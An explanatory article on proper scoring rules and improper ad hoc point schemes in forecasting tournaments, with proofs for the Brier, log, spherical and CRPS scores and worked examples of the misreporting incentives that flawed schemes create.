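# Proper scoring rules and ad hoc point schemes in forecasting tournaments

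## How a probability forecast is scored

In a forecasting tournament, people or computer programs state probabilities for future events and receive points once the outcomes are known. The formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into points is called a scoring rule. Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If the rule is *strictly proper*, every other report has a worse expected score. Many contests have instead used ad hoc point schemes, chosen because they were simple or appealing, without a proof that honest reports have the best expected score. This matters to anyone who uses the forecasts, because under such a scheme a forecaster may have a reason to state a probability she does not believe.

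The subject began in meteorology, where people had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasters who found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to analyse the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. In a 1951 lecture published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), the statistician I. J. Good suggested encouraging accurate probability estimates with a method based on the logarithm of the probability. According to Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, he even suggested that the funding of Britain's Met Office should vary with the score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025),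 in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

The best-known public tournaments now run online. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open, which grew out of a multi-year research project on the wisdom of crowds, uses the Brier score. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, holds a yearly contest on the American college basketball championship. It switched that contest from a logarithmic score to the Brier score in 2023 (Pleuss and Turner, *Model Deep Dive*), and the latest one drew 3,485 entries (LaRock, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, 2026). Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers developers of forecasting bots $175,000 in prizes a year. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence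 now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

### One question, from opening to prize

One question in the spring 2026 round of the contest for bots (Metaculus, 2026) was whether, before 15 March 2026, OpenAI would file a first registration statement with the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. The answer is either yes or no, and a forecaster states a probability of yes, say 40%.

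Later, someone officially decides what happened, and this decision is called the question's resolution. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the usual procedure. Staff rely on credible news reports unless the question names a particular source, and in doubtful cases they may consult outside experts or declare the question void.

While a question is open, a forecaster can update her forecast, and each forecast stands until she replaces it. On Good Judgment Open she cannot delete a forecast, so she cannot withdraw to avoid a bad score. The site scores each day on which she had a forecast standing and averages the scores. Metaculus does the same by the second. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that stays open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on day one, says 40% on day two, moves to 70% on day three, keeps it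 there on day four and ends at 80%. On a scale where 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, her daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and her score for the question is their average, +27.

Most sites also compare a forecaster with other people. Metaculus does this with the Peer score, which is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Her Peer score is 100 times the average difference between her log score and each other forecaster's on the same question. If three people say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. Metaculus ranks entrants by their total Peer score over the tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. Three entrants with totals of 300, 200 and 100 would receive $900,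 $400 and $100 from a pool of $1,400.

Organisers vary how they score forecasts, including which forecasts count. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), forecasters could update their forecasts all year, but only those standing on 17 January counted towards the contest ranking and the $10,000 in prizes. Later updates affected only Metaculus's own leaderboards.

### Expected score

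A forecaster chooses her report before she knows the outcome, so she should judge it by its expected score, which is the average of the scores she could get, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she believes the event has probability *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is *q* times the score for *p* when the event happens, plus (1 − *q*) times the score for *p* when it does not.

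The simplest scheme anyone is likely to think of awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. It looks fair, and it rewards forecasts that land closer to the truth. Metaculus shows what is wrong with it by asking whether a fair die will come up six. The honest answer is 1/6, about 17%. On five rolls out of six that report earns 0.83 and on the sixth it earns 0.17, for an average of 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% instead earns 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, which averages 0.80. She knows perfectly well that the chance is 17%, and the scheme pays her to say something else. (Saying 0% would pay better still, at 0.83.)

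Neither of the two rules in common use has this fault. The Brier score is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of the event and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% and sees the event happen scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Good Judgment Open reports 0.18 for the same forecast because, like Brier in 1950, it adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes", so its scale runs from 0 to 2. Published Brier scores come in both versions, and a reader comparing two of them has to check which is which.

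The log score is

ln(probability given to what happened)

and higher is better. The forecaster who said 70% scores ln 0.7, or −0.36. The best possible score is 0, for certainty in the right answer.

The die gives these averages under the three rules:

| Report for "six" | Points equal the probability (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
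| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Under both the log score and the Brier score, the honest report about this die has the best expected score. A mathematical proof shows that the same is true for any belief a forecaster might hold.

The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that then doesn't happen lowers a forecaster's log score by 2.3 points, while the same move would have raised it by only 0.009 if the event had happened. When the event doesn't happen, the move increases her Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which Metaculus prevents by keeping yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

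The choice of rule can also change who wins. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match that Brazil wins against Ghana. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, while another gave 55%, 45% and zero. The second does better under the log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result. The first does better under the Brier score, which also depends on how the remaining probability was divided between the other outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however many questions they answer. A proper rule rewards honest forecasts, but the organiser must still decide which kinds of error to penalise most.

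### Calibration

A 30% forecast is not wrong just because the event happened, so judging probabilities requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events to which she gave a 30% probability should happen.

Brier published an early check of this kind, on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave rain a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more common when they gave higher probabilities, but their highest probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

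Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell wet days from dry ones, and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale. The actual forecaster, who varied the probabilities, scored better, at 0.19. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones, which is one reason tournaments rank people by score and not by calibration.

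### Rule, total and prize

"Proper" describes a rule for scoring a single question, such as the Brier or log score, although people often apply the term to a whole tournament that uses one. The organiser also has to decide how to combine scores across questions and how to convert the totals into rank or money. Either step can give forecasters an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe, even if the scoring rule is proper.

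A contest that ranks people by their average Brier score gives them a reason to skip questions they know little about. If a forecaster averages 0.10 and has no idea about a question, an honest 50% would score 0.25 whatever happens and worsen her average. *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, a wiki page on a discussion forum, lists this as the weakness of plain averages. It adds that scoring people against the crowd, as Good Judgment Open does, encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the crowd. Summing log-based scores encourages people to answer as many questions as possible, which is partly why Metaculus chose sums for its bot contest. In spring 2026 one bot finished 41st after answering only 51 of the 297 questions, although its average score was good enough for the top five. Fifty-one questions were too few to tell whether it was an excellent forecaster or a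 lucky one.

Averaging scores over time can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a question stays open for two days, and a forecaster thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and a 20% chance on the second, or 40% in all. If the site averaged her score only over the days until the event happened or the question closed, her first-day forecast would make up the whole score if the event came on day one, and half of it otherwise. Weighted by their probabilities, the cases where the event happens would count for 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the cases where it does not would count for half of 0.6, also 0.3. Her best first-day report would therefore be 50%, though she believes 40%. Metaculus avoids this by counting the days after an early resolution as zeros, so that the first-day forecast has the same weight whatever happens. As a result, some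 users ask why they got such a small score for being right.

When a tournament subtracts other people's scores from a forecaster's own, the same report is still best for her, because her forecast cannot alter their scores. But she now benefits when they do badly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a forecaster opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself.

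MacKay points out that a reward is usually not proper unless it is a linear function of a proper score. A weather forecaster whose bonus rises linearly with her score should be honest, but she may do better by gambling if the bonus is paid only above some threshold. Contests that reward only the top places have the same problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that entrants can often improve their chance of coming first by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Prizes need not be cash; the Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a conference. Metaculus's squared totals are also nonlinear, and the site claims only that its method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has a sufficiently large number of independent questions.

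### Forecasts about AI

The question about OpenAI's share filing had a deadline less than ten weeks after its contest began. The probabilities that matter most for planning around AI usually concern much later events, such as the year AI systems will be able to do most paid work. A forecast about 2040 may not be scored until 2040, and so far few forecasts of this kind have reached their deadlines.

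The recent success of AI forecasters does not fill that gap. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI agents are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that result for ordinary questions and asks how far it extends to other kinds, including conditional questions about what will happen if a government adopts some policy. Conditional questions are close to what a planner wants to know, but they are awkward to score because, if the condition is never met, a site such as Good Judgment Open voids the question and the forecast gets no score.

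## Which scoring rules make honest reporting optimal: the proofs

The die example covered only a believed probability of one in six. A few lines of algebra extend the result to any probability a forecaster could believe. In the proofs, *p* is the probability she believes and *q* is the probability she reports, which reverses the letters used for expected scores above. The outcome *y* is still 1 or 0.

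### The Brier score

If the event happens, the forecaster's penalty is (1 − *q*)². If it does not, her penalty is *q*². She gives these two cases probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, so her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Multiplying out the brackets leaves *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². Adding and subtracting *p*² turns that into

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term does not contain *q*, so her report cannot change it. The first term is a square, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has a lower expected penalty than any other, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Reporting *q* instead of *p* raises her expected penalty by exactly (*q* − *p*)².

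Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance between her report and her belief. The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the event, and would be 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for something she was sure of.

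### The log score

Under the log score she expects

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

and higher is better. As *q* rises, this changes at the rate

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The rate is positive while *q* is below *p* and negative once *q* is above it. Her expected score therefore rises until her report reaches her belief and then falls, so the honest report is again the only best one. A Metaculus forecaster who believes 0.01% should enter the site's minimum of 0.1%, since any higher report would lower her expected score further.

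Subtracting the expected score of a report *q* from that of the honest report gives the price of the misreport:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she reports 90%, a loss of about 0.15. Unlike under the Brier score, the loss depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. If she reports 50%, which is also 20 points off, she expects to lose only 0.08.

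Course notes by Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, derive both scores from one equation. Suppose a rule pays *f*(probability given to what happened). If honesty is best, a small change in an honest report must bring no gain, which requires

*p f*′(*p*) = (1 − *p*) *f*′(1 − *p*)

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. Choosing *f*′(*p*) = 1/*p* makes both sides equal to 1 and leads to the log score. Choosing *f*′(*p*) = 1 − *p* makes both sides *p*(1 − *p*) and leads to the Brier score, apart from its scale. The scheme that simply pays out the stated probability has a slope of 1 everywhere, and the equation then holds only at 50%.

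### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

Infinitely many other rules are proper, and one theorem describes them all. Here, higher scores are better, so the Brier score has a minus sign in front of it.

A fixed report *q* earns one score if the event happens and another if it does not. Its expected score is therefore a straight line as a function of the forecaster's belief *p*, running from the "no" score at *p* = 0 to the "yes" score at *p* = 1. Every possible report has its own line. A forecaster with belief *p* chooses the report whose line is highest at *p*, and the rule is proper if that is always the honest report, *q* = *p*.

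Now let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster. Under a proper rule, *G* traces the highest of all the lines at each point, and a curve formed in this way is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The line for report *q* touches the curve at *q* and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. The two ends of the tangent are the two scores:

*S*(*q*, *y*) = *G*(*q*) + *G*′(*q*)(*y* − *q*)

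The argument also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve and use the formula to define a scoring rule. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects *G*(*q*) + *G*′(*q*)(*p* − *q*), which is the height above *p* of the tangent drawn at *q*. A convex curve never goes below its tangents, so she cannot expect more than *G*(*p*), and she gets *G*(*p*) by being honest. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. (Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing will do.)

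McCarthy stated the result in 1956 but left out the proofs, according to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021). Leonard Savage proved it in 1971 for rules whose scores are all finite, which excludes the log score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proved a version that allows infinite penalties and applies to forecasts of numbers as well as of yes/no events.

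For the Brier score, the curve is *G*(*q*) = *q*² − *q*, which is convex, with a value of 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Its slope is 2*q* − 1. Putting both into the formula gives the Brier scores, −(1 − *q*)² for "yes" and −*q*² for "no". The tangent at 90% rises from −0.81 at 0% to −0.01 at 100%. At a belief of 70%, the tangent is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so the gap is 0.04, the same as in the earlier algebra.

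The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this gap, known as a Bregman divergence, also measures the value of information. If new evidence moves a forecaster from 90% to 70%, she now expects to score 0.04 better by reporting 70% than by reporting 90%. A proper rule therefore gives her a reason to do research as well as to report her findings honestly.

For the log score, the curve is *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). It becomes infinitely steep at both ends, which produces the infinite penalties. A third well-known rule, the spherical score, comes from the curve √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). The score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by that square root. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the rule to psychology in the 1960s.

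The spherical score has a short geometric proof, which treats the belief as an arrow with coordinates (*p*, 1 − *p*) and the report as an arrow with coordinates (*q*, 1 − *q*). Dividing by the square root scales the report's arrow to length 1. The expected score is then the length of the belief's arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is largest when both arrows point the same way, which happens only if *q* = *p*.

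For a forecaster who believes 70%, misreports cost the following amounts under the three rules:

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 70% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |

The rules have different scales, so losses can only be compared within a column. Raising the report from 90% to 99% roughly doubles the loss under the Brier and spherical scores and multiplies it by five under the log score.

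The theorem also covers rules that are proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which awards a point if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs. Its curve is two straight lines that meet at 50%. Honest reporting is optimal, but a forecaster who believes 70% would do just as well by reporting 51% or 99%, so the organiser learns only which side of 50% the forecaster is on.

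### Choosing among proper rules

A forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would have the best expected score under every proper rule. Savage concluded that any reason for preferring one rule to another must come from how real forecasters fall short of that ideal, and Machete (2011) starts from this remark. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error.

To see the difference, suppose people use the forecast to decide whether to buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Each person is offered a different price between $0 and $1, and buys if the forecast is higher than that price. If the event doesn't happen, each buyer loses the price they paid. If it does happen, each person who declined misses a gain of $1 minus their price. When the prices are spread evenly, the average loss caused by the forecast is half its Brier score. Giving each price *c* the weight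 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which makes prices near $0 and $1 count more, produces the log score instead.

Gneiting and Raftery give the general version, a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish under which, with mild technical conditions, every proper rule for yes/no questions corresponds to some way of weighting such decisions. An organiser can therefore choose a rule to suit the decisions the forecasts will inform. If they concern rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% decides whether a precaution is worth its cost, the log score is suitable because it gives those decisions heavy weight. The Brier score barely penalises that difference. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses 0.00008 of a Brier point on average, the same as if she believed 50% and reported 50.9%. Under the log score, the average loss from the first misreport is about 87 times the loss from the second.

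In an essay on its scoring system, Metaculus says it uses log scores because they are more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting consequential events in that range is one of its main goals. However, the heavy penalty for one confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts on other questions.

The two rules can disagree about which forecaster is better even on yes/no questions. For example, Ann and Beth answer the same ten questions, Ann with 99% each time and Beth with 75%, and nine of the ten events happen.

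| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) | Average spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (99%) | 0.098 | −0.470 | 0.901 |
| Beth (75%) | 0.113 | −0.398 | 0.885 |

Ann wins under the Brier and spherical scores, and Beth wins under the log score. If events of this kind really do happen 90% of the time, the rules would still disagree after more questions. Ann is 9 percentage points too high and Beth is 15 too low, so Ann is closer as the Brier score measures it. But Ann's forecasts imply that one event in a hundred will fail to happen, when the true figure is one in ten, and the log score penalizes that more than Beth's excessive caution.

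Machete (2014), in *Contrasting probabilistic scoring rules*, finds the same pattern more generally. The log score favours errors towards more uncertainty, the spherical score favours errors towards less, and the other rules in the comparison treat both directions equally. In the earlier table of misreports, for example, 50% and 90% are equally far from 70%, but the log score penalises 50% less and the spherical score penalises 90% less. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, judged that the quadratic (Brier) and spherical rules rank forecasters poorly after the event compared with the log rule. That conclusion depends on the view that only the probability given to the actual outcome should count, which people dispute for questions with several possible answers.

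### Several options, numbers and dates

With several options, the forecaster reports a probability *q*ᵢ for each option *i*. If the Brier score adds up the squared errors across options, misreporting worsens the expected score by the sum of (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)². Under the log score, it worsens the expected score by the sum of *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). This sum is never negative, because ln *z* is at most *z* − 1. The expected gain from misreporting is the negative of this sum, or the sum of *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). It is therefore at most the sum of *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

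With three or more options, the log score is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, apart from changes of scale. The reasoning extends Zhang and Ding's equation. If the score is *f*(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest forecaster must gain nothing by shifting a little probability from option A to option B, so *p f*′(*p*) must be the same at A's probability as at B's. With a third option, B's probability can vary while A's stays fixed, so *p f*′(*p*) must be the same for every probability, and only a logarithm has that property. With two options, the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", which is why the Brier score could also satisfy the equation.

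Researchers disagree about whether a rule should ignore the probabilities a forecaster gave to outcomes that did not occur. José Bernardo, who proved a version of this result in 1979, argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the truth. But Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have wanted near misses to earn some credit. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who put most of her probability on 19 seems to deserve more than one who put most of hers on 5.

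When the answer is a number or a date, the forecaster reports a density, a curve that is high where she thinks the answer is likely to be. The log score, which is the logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer, remains strictly proper. The height itself is not a proper score. If her belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.28, while reporting a narrow spike in the middle can give almost 0.40.

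Even the log version has a weakness when the answers can take only certain values, such as rounded numbers. A forecaster can put extremely thin, tall spikes on those values and collect enormous scores. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton. Metaculus limits how tall a density can be and adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density so that no answer brings an extreme penalty.

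The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability the forecaster gives to the answer being *t* or less. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *t*})² d*t*

where *y* is now the true number and **1**{*y* ≤ *t*} equals 1 if *y* is at most *t* and 0 otherwise. For any single threshold *t*, the squared term is the Brier score on the yes/no question "Will the answer be *t* or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. An honest *F*(*t*) is best at each threshold, so an honest curve is best overall, and a misreport costs the squared gap between the reported and believed cumulative curves, added up over all thresholds.

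Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be 10 degrees and a 50% chance that it will be 11, while another gives 50% to 10 and 50% to 20. If the temperature is 10, their log scores are equal, because both gave 10 degrees the same probability. CRPS squares the error in the cumulative probability and integrates it over temperature. The first forecaster's error was 0.5 over one degree, which gives a CRPS of 0.25. The second's was 0.5 over ten degrees, which gives 2.5. CRPS is in the same units as the question, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

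Because of those units, a question measured in dollars can outweigh one measured in years when an organiser adds up scores. Waghmare and Ziegel note that even within one unit, the CRPS gives more weight to quantities that vary widely. They also point out that under almost any proper scoring rule, whatever a forecaster believes, some report is wrong about the far tail yet has an expected score as close as one likes to that of the honest report. Scores are therefore a poor check on what a forecaster thinks about extreme outcomes.

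Metaculus considered switching to a CRPS-type score and asked its users. Many found it counterintuitive that the log score gave no credit for being close, but many found the alternative hard to understand for forecasts with two separate peaks. Users were fairly evenly split, and the site kept the log score.

### Adding, weighting and dividing scores

Multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report is best. Neither does adding or subtracting a quantity that the forecaster cannot affect, even if it depends on the outcome. This is why the subtraction in the Peer score is harmless. Robin Hanson used the same fact to design a prediction market in which each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and receives the difference between the two scores. The previous forecast is fixed when she arrives, so honest reporting maximises her expected payoff from that trade.

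A sum of proper scores is also proper, because its expected value is the sum of the individual expected values, and honest reports maximise each of those. Expected values add whether or not the events are independent, so this holds even for closely related questions. An organiser can also weight the questions, as Metaculus does when several overlap, provided the weights do not depend on the outcomes.

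Weights that do depend on the outcome break the proof. Suppose an organiser finds events that happen more interesting than events that don't, and counts them double. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty becomes 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Her best report now has twice the odds of her belief, so if she believes 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, she should report odds of 4 to 3, which is 57%. The log score has the same flaw under the same weights. If the organiser scores only the events that happened, the forecaster should report 100% for every event. The earlier example of averaging only until a question resolves also used weights that depend on the outcome.

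An organiser who cares most about extreme outcomes can avoid the problem by weighting thresholds instead. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a version of the CRPS in which thresholds above 30 degrees, for example, count double. The organiser sets these weights in advance and they apply whether or not the day is hot, so honest reporting remains optimal.

Dividing by a total that depends on the outcome has the same effect as outcome-dependent weights, and it is easier to do by accident. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's total Brier penalty divided by that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency. Dividing by the reference can encourage dishonest reports, even though it looks like a fair way to adjust for difficulty. If the reference forecast on a single question is 20%, its penalty is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, so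 the forecaster's own penalty counts sixteen times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes 40% maximizes her expected skill score by reporting 4%, which gives her +0.4, compared with −1.6 for reporting 40%.

With many questions, any one outcome hardly changes the total in the denominator. If there are 99 other questions and the reference's penalties on them add up to 15.84 (an average of 0.16 each), the forecaster who believes 40% should report about 39%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery still consider the skill score improper, and reject a 2004 paper that claimed otherwise. The flaw may be too small to matter in a large tournament but could be serious in a contest with a handful of questions. An organiser who wants to adjust for difficulty can subtract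 the reference's score instead of dividing by it.

Flaws of this sort are easy to overlook, even in scores that statisticians have designed with care. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2022 result showing that several published scores for the timing of events, including a variant of the CRPS, are improper when some of the events have not happened yet.

### What the proofs assume

All the proofs assume that the forecaster wants to maximize her expected points. That is reasonable if each extra point is worth the same to her. Someone who dislikes risk will usually move her report towards 50% to make her score less variable. Experimenters try to prevent this by paying in lottery tickets instead of money. Bickel found that the log score is often the least affected of the three rules when people do not value points linearly.

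A stake in the outcome does not by itself undermine the proofs, although they are often said to require that the forecaster has none. If she will lose $1,000 when the event happens, but she values money linearly and cannot influence the event, her report does not affect the loss. The stake matters if she is averse to risk, because she can then use her forecast as insurance by overstating the chance of the event that would hurt her. It also matters if her forecast can influence the event, as a published warning about a bank might, because she may then care more about the forecast's effect than its score.

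The scoring rule can give a forecaster a reason to interfere with the event. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 when the event has probability 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain, so she can improve her expected score if she is able to cause or prevent the event. Every strictly proper rule has this problem, because the curve *G* is always convex and highest at an endpoint.

Finally, the proofs assume that nothing else rewards the forecaster for a particular report. Even a small outside reward can make misreporting optimal, because a small misreport barely worsens her expected score. Under the Brier score, reporting 75% when she believes 70% worsens it by 0.0025. If an employer or an audience likes bold forecasts, and their approval is worth only 0.001 of a Brier point to her for each percentage point she adds, her best report is five percentage points above what she believes.

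## What common point schemes reward instead: worked calculations

To see what an improper scheme rewards, we find the report *q* that maximizes the forecaster's expected points and compare it with her belief *p*. The same method proves that the Brier and log scores are proper. These calculations assume that she only wants as many points as possible. Prizes for the top few places distort reports in another way, which Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen simulated in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

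### Picks, probabilities and confidence points

The simplest contest gives one point to anyone on the right side of 50%. This is the zero-one score described earlier, under which any report on the same side of 50% as the forecaster's belief earns the same score as the honest one. It also gives her little reason to do research. If a day's reading could move her to 60% or 80% but never below 50%, she would make the same pick either way, so the reading would not change her score.

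Paying points equal to the probability given to what happened seems to ask for more, but it collects no more information. The expected points are

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

which is a straight line in *q*. If she believes anything above 50%, the line slopes upwards and her best report is 100%. If she believes anything below 50%, her best report is 0%. A forecaster at 51% and another at 99% both report 100%.

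The straight-line scheme can reappear inside one based on the Brier score. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a "Brier Index" for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. They first called it strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the square root cancels the square, which leaves the straight-line scheme. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. A forecaster who believes 70% on every question maximizes their expected index by reporting 100% if there are two independent questions, but only about 72% if there are ten. ForecastBench uses hundreds and takes the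 root after averaging, so its rankings are unaffected. If it took the root on each question and then averaged, the incentive would remain however many questions there were.

Office pools on American football often use confidence points. With ten games, an entrant picks ten winners, assigns each pick a different number from 1 to 10, and collects the numbers on the picks that win. Her expected total is the sum of each number times the probability that the pick is right. Suppose she has put 9 points on a team she gives a 60% chance and 4 on a team she gives 80%. Swapping the numbers raises her expected points from those two games from 8.6 to 9.6. The same kind of swap helps whenever a less likely pick carries more points, so she maximizes her expected total by ranking her picks in order of how likely she thinks they are to win.

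The scheme therefore rewards forecasters for ranking their picks truthfully, but their entries don't show the probabilities they assign. Someone who gives her three picks 95%, 90% and 85% submits the same 3, 2, 1 as someone who gives them 60%, 55% and 52%.

### Distance from a number

In other contests, entrants submit a single number and are ranked by their distance from the answer. If a forecaster raises her guess by one unit, her distance grows by one when the answer is lower and shrinks by one when it is higher. She should keep raising her guess as long as she thinks the answer is more likely to be above it than below it. Her best guess is therefore her median, the number she thinks the answer is equally likely to fall above or below.

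Suppose a forecaster thinks a strike has a 30% chance of lasting 10 days, a 30% chance of lasting 20 and a 40% chance of lasting 100. If the contest scores guesses by their distance from the actual length, her best guess is her median, 20 days, which has an expected distance of 35 days. Her mean, 49 days, has an expected distance of about 41, and the most likely length, 100 days, has an expected distance of 51. If the contest used squared distance, her best guess would be the mean, and if it gave points only for an exact hit, her best guess would be 100 days.

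Absolute distance is thus a simple and proper scheme for eliciting medians, but the guesses don't show the spread of a forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who is sure the strike will last 20 days gives the same answer as one whose median is 20 but who thinks 100 is quite possible. An organiser who reads the guesses as averages will also be misled, since a company that budgeted for 20 days here would face 49 on average.

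This also explains why the straight-line scheme fails for probabilities. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the scheme measures the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the median outcome. For a die with a 17% chance of showing a six, the best report is therefore 0 rather than 17%.

### Ratios to a reference

The earlier example of a skill score, in which a forecaster who believed 40% did best by reporting 4%, is one case of a general formula. On a single question with a reference of *r*, the expected ratio of her Brier penalty to the reference's is

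*p*(1 − *q*)²/(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²/*r*²

and the report that minimises it has the odds of her belief multiplied by (*r*/(1 − *r*))². The reference in that example was 20%, which makes the multiplier 1/16. With a reference of 80% the multiplier is 16, and the same forecaster should report 91%. Only a reference of 50% leaves her honest.

If every forecaster did this calculation, the organiser could reverse it and recover their beliefs. In practice some will report their true beliefs instead, so a report of 4% might mean a belief of 4% or 40%.

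### Choosing which questions to answer

Scoring forecasters by their average Brier score gives them a reason to skip questions they know little about. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. If she averages 0.16, answering any question with a probability between 20% and 80% raises her expected average penalty, so she should skip it even if she knows the probability exactly.

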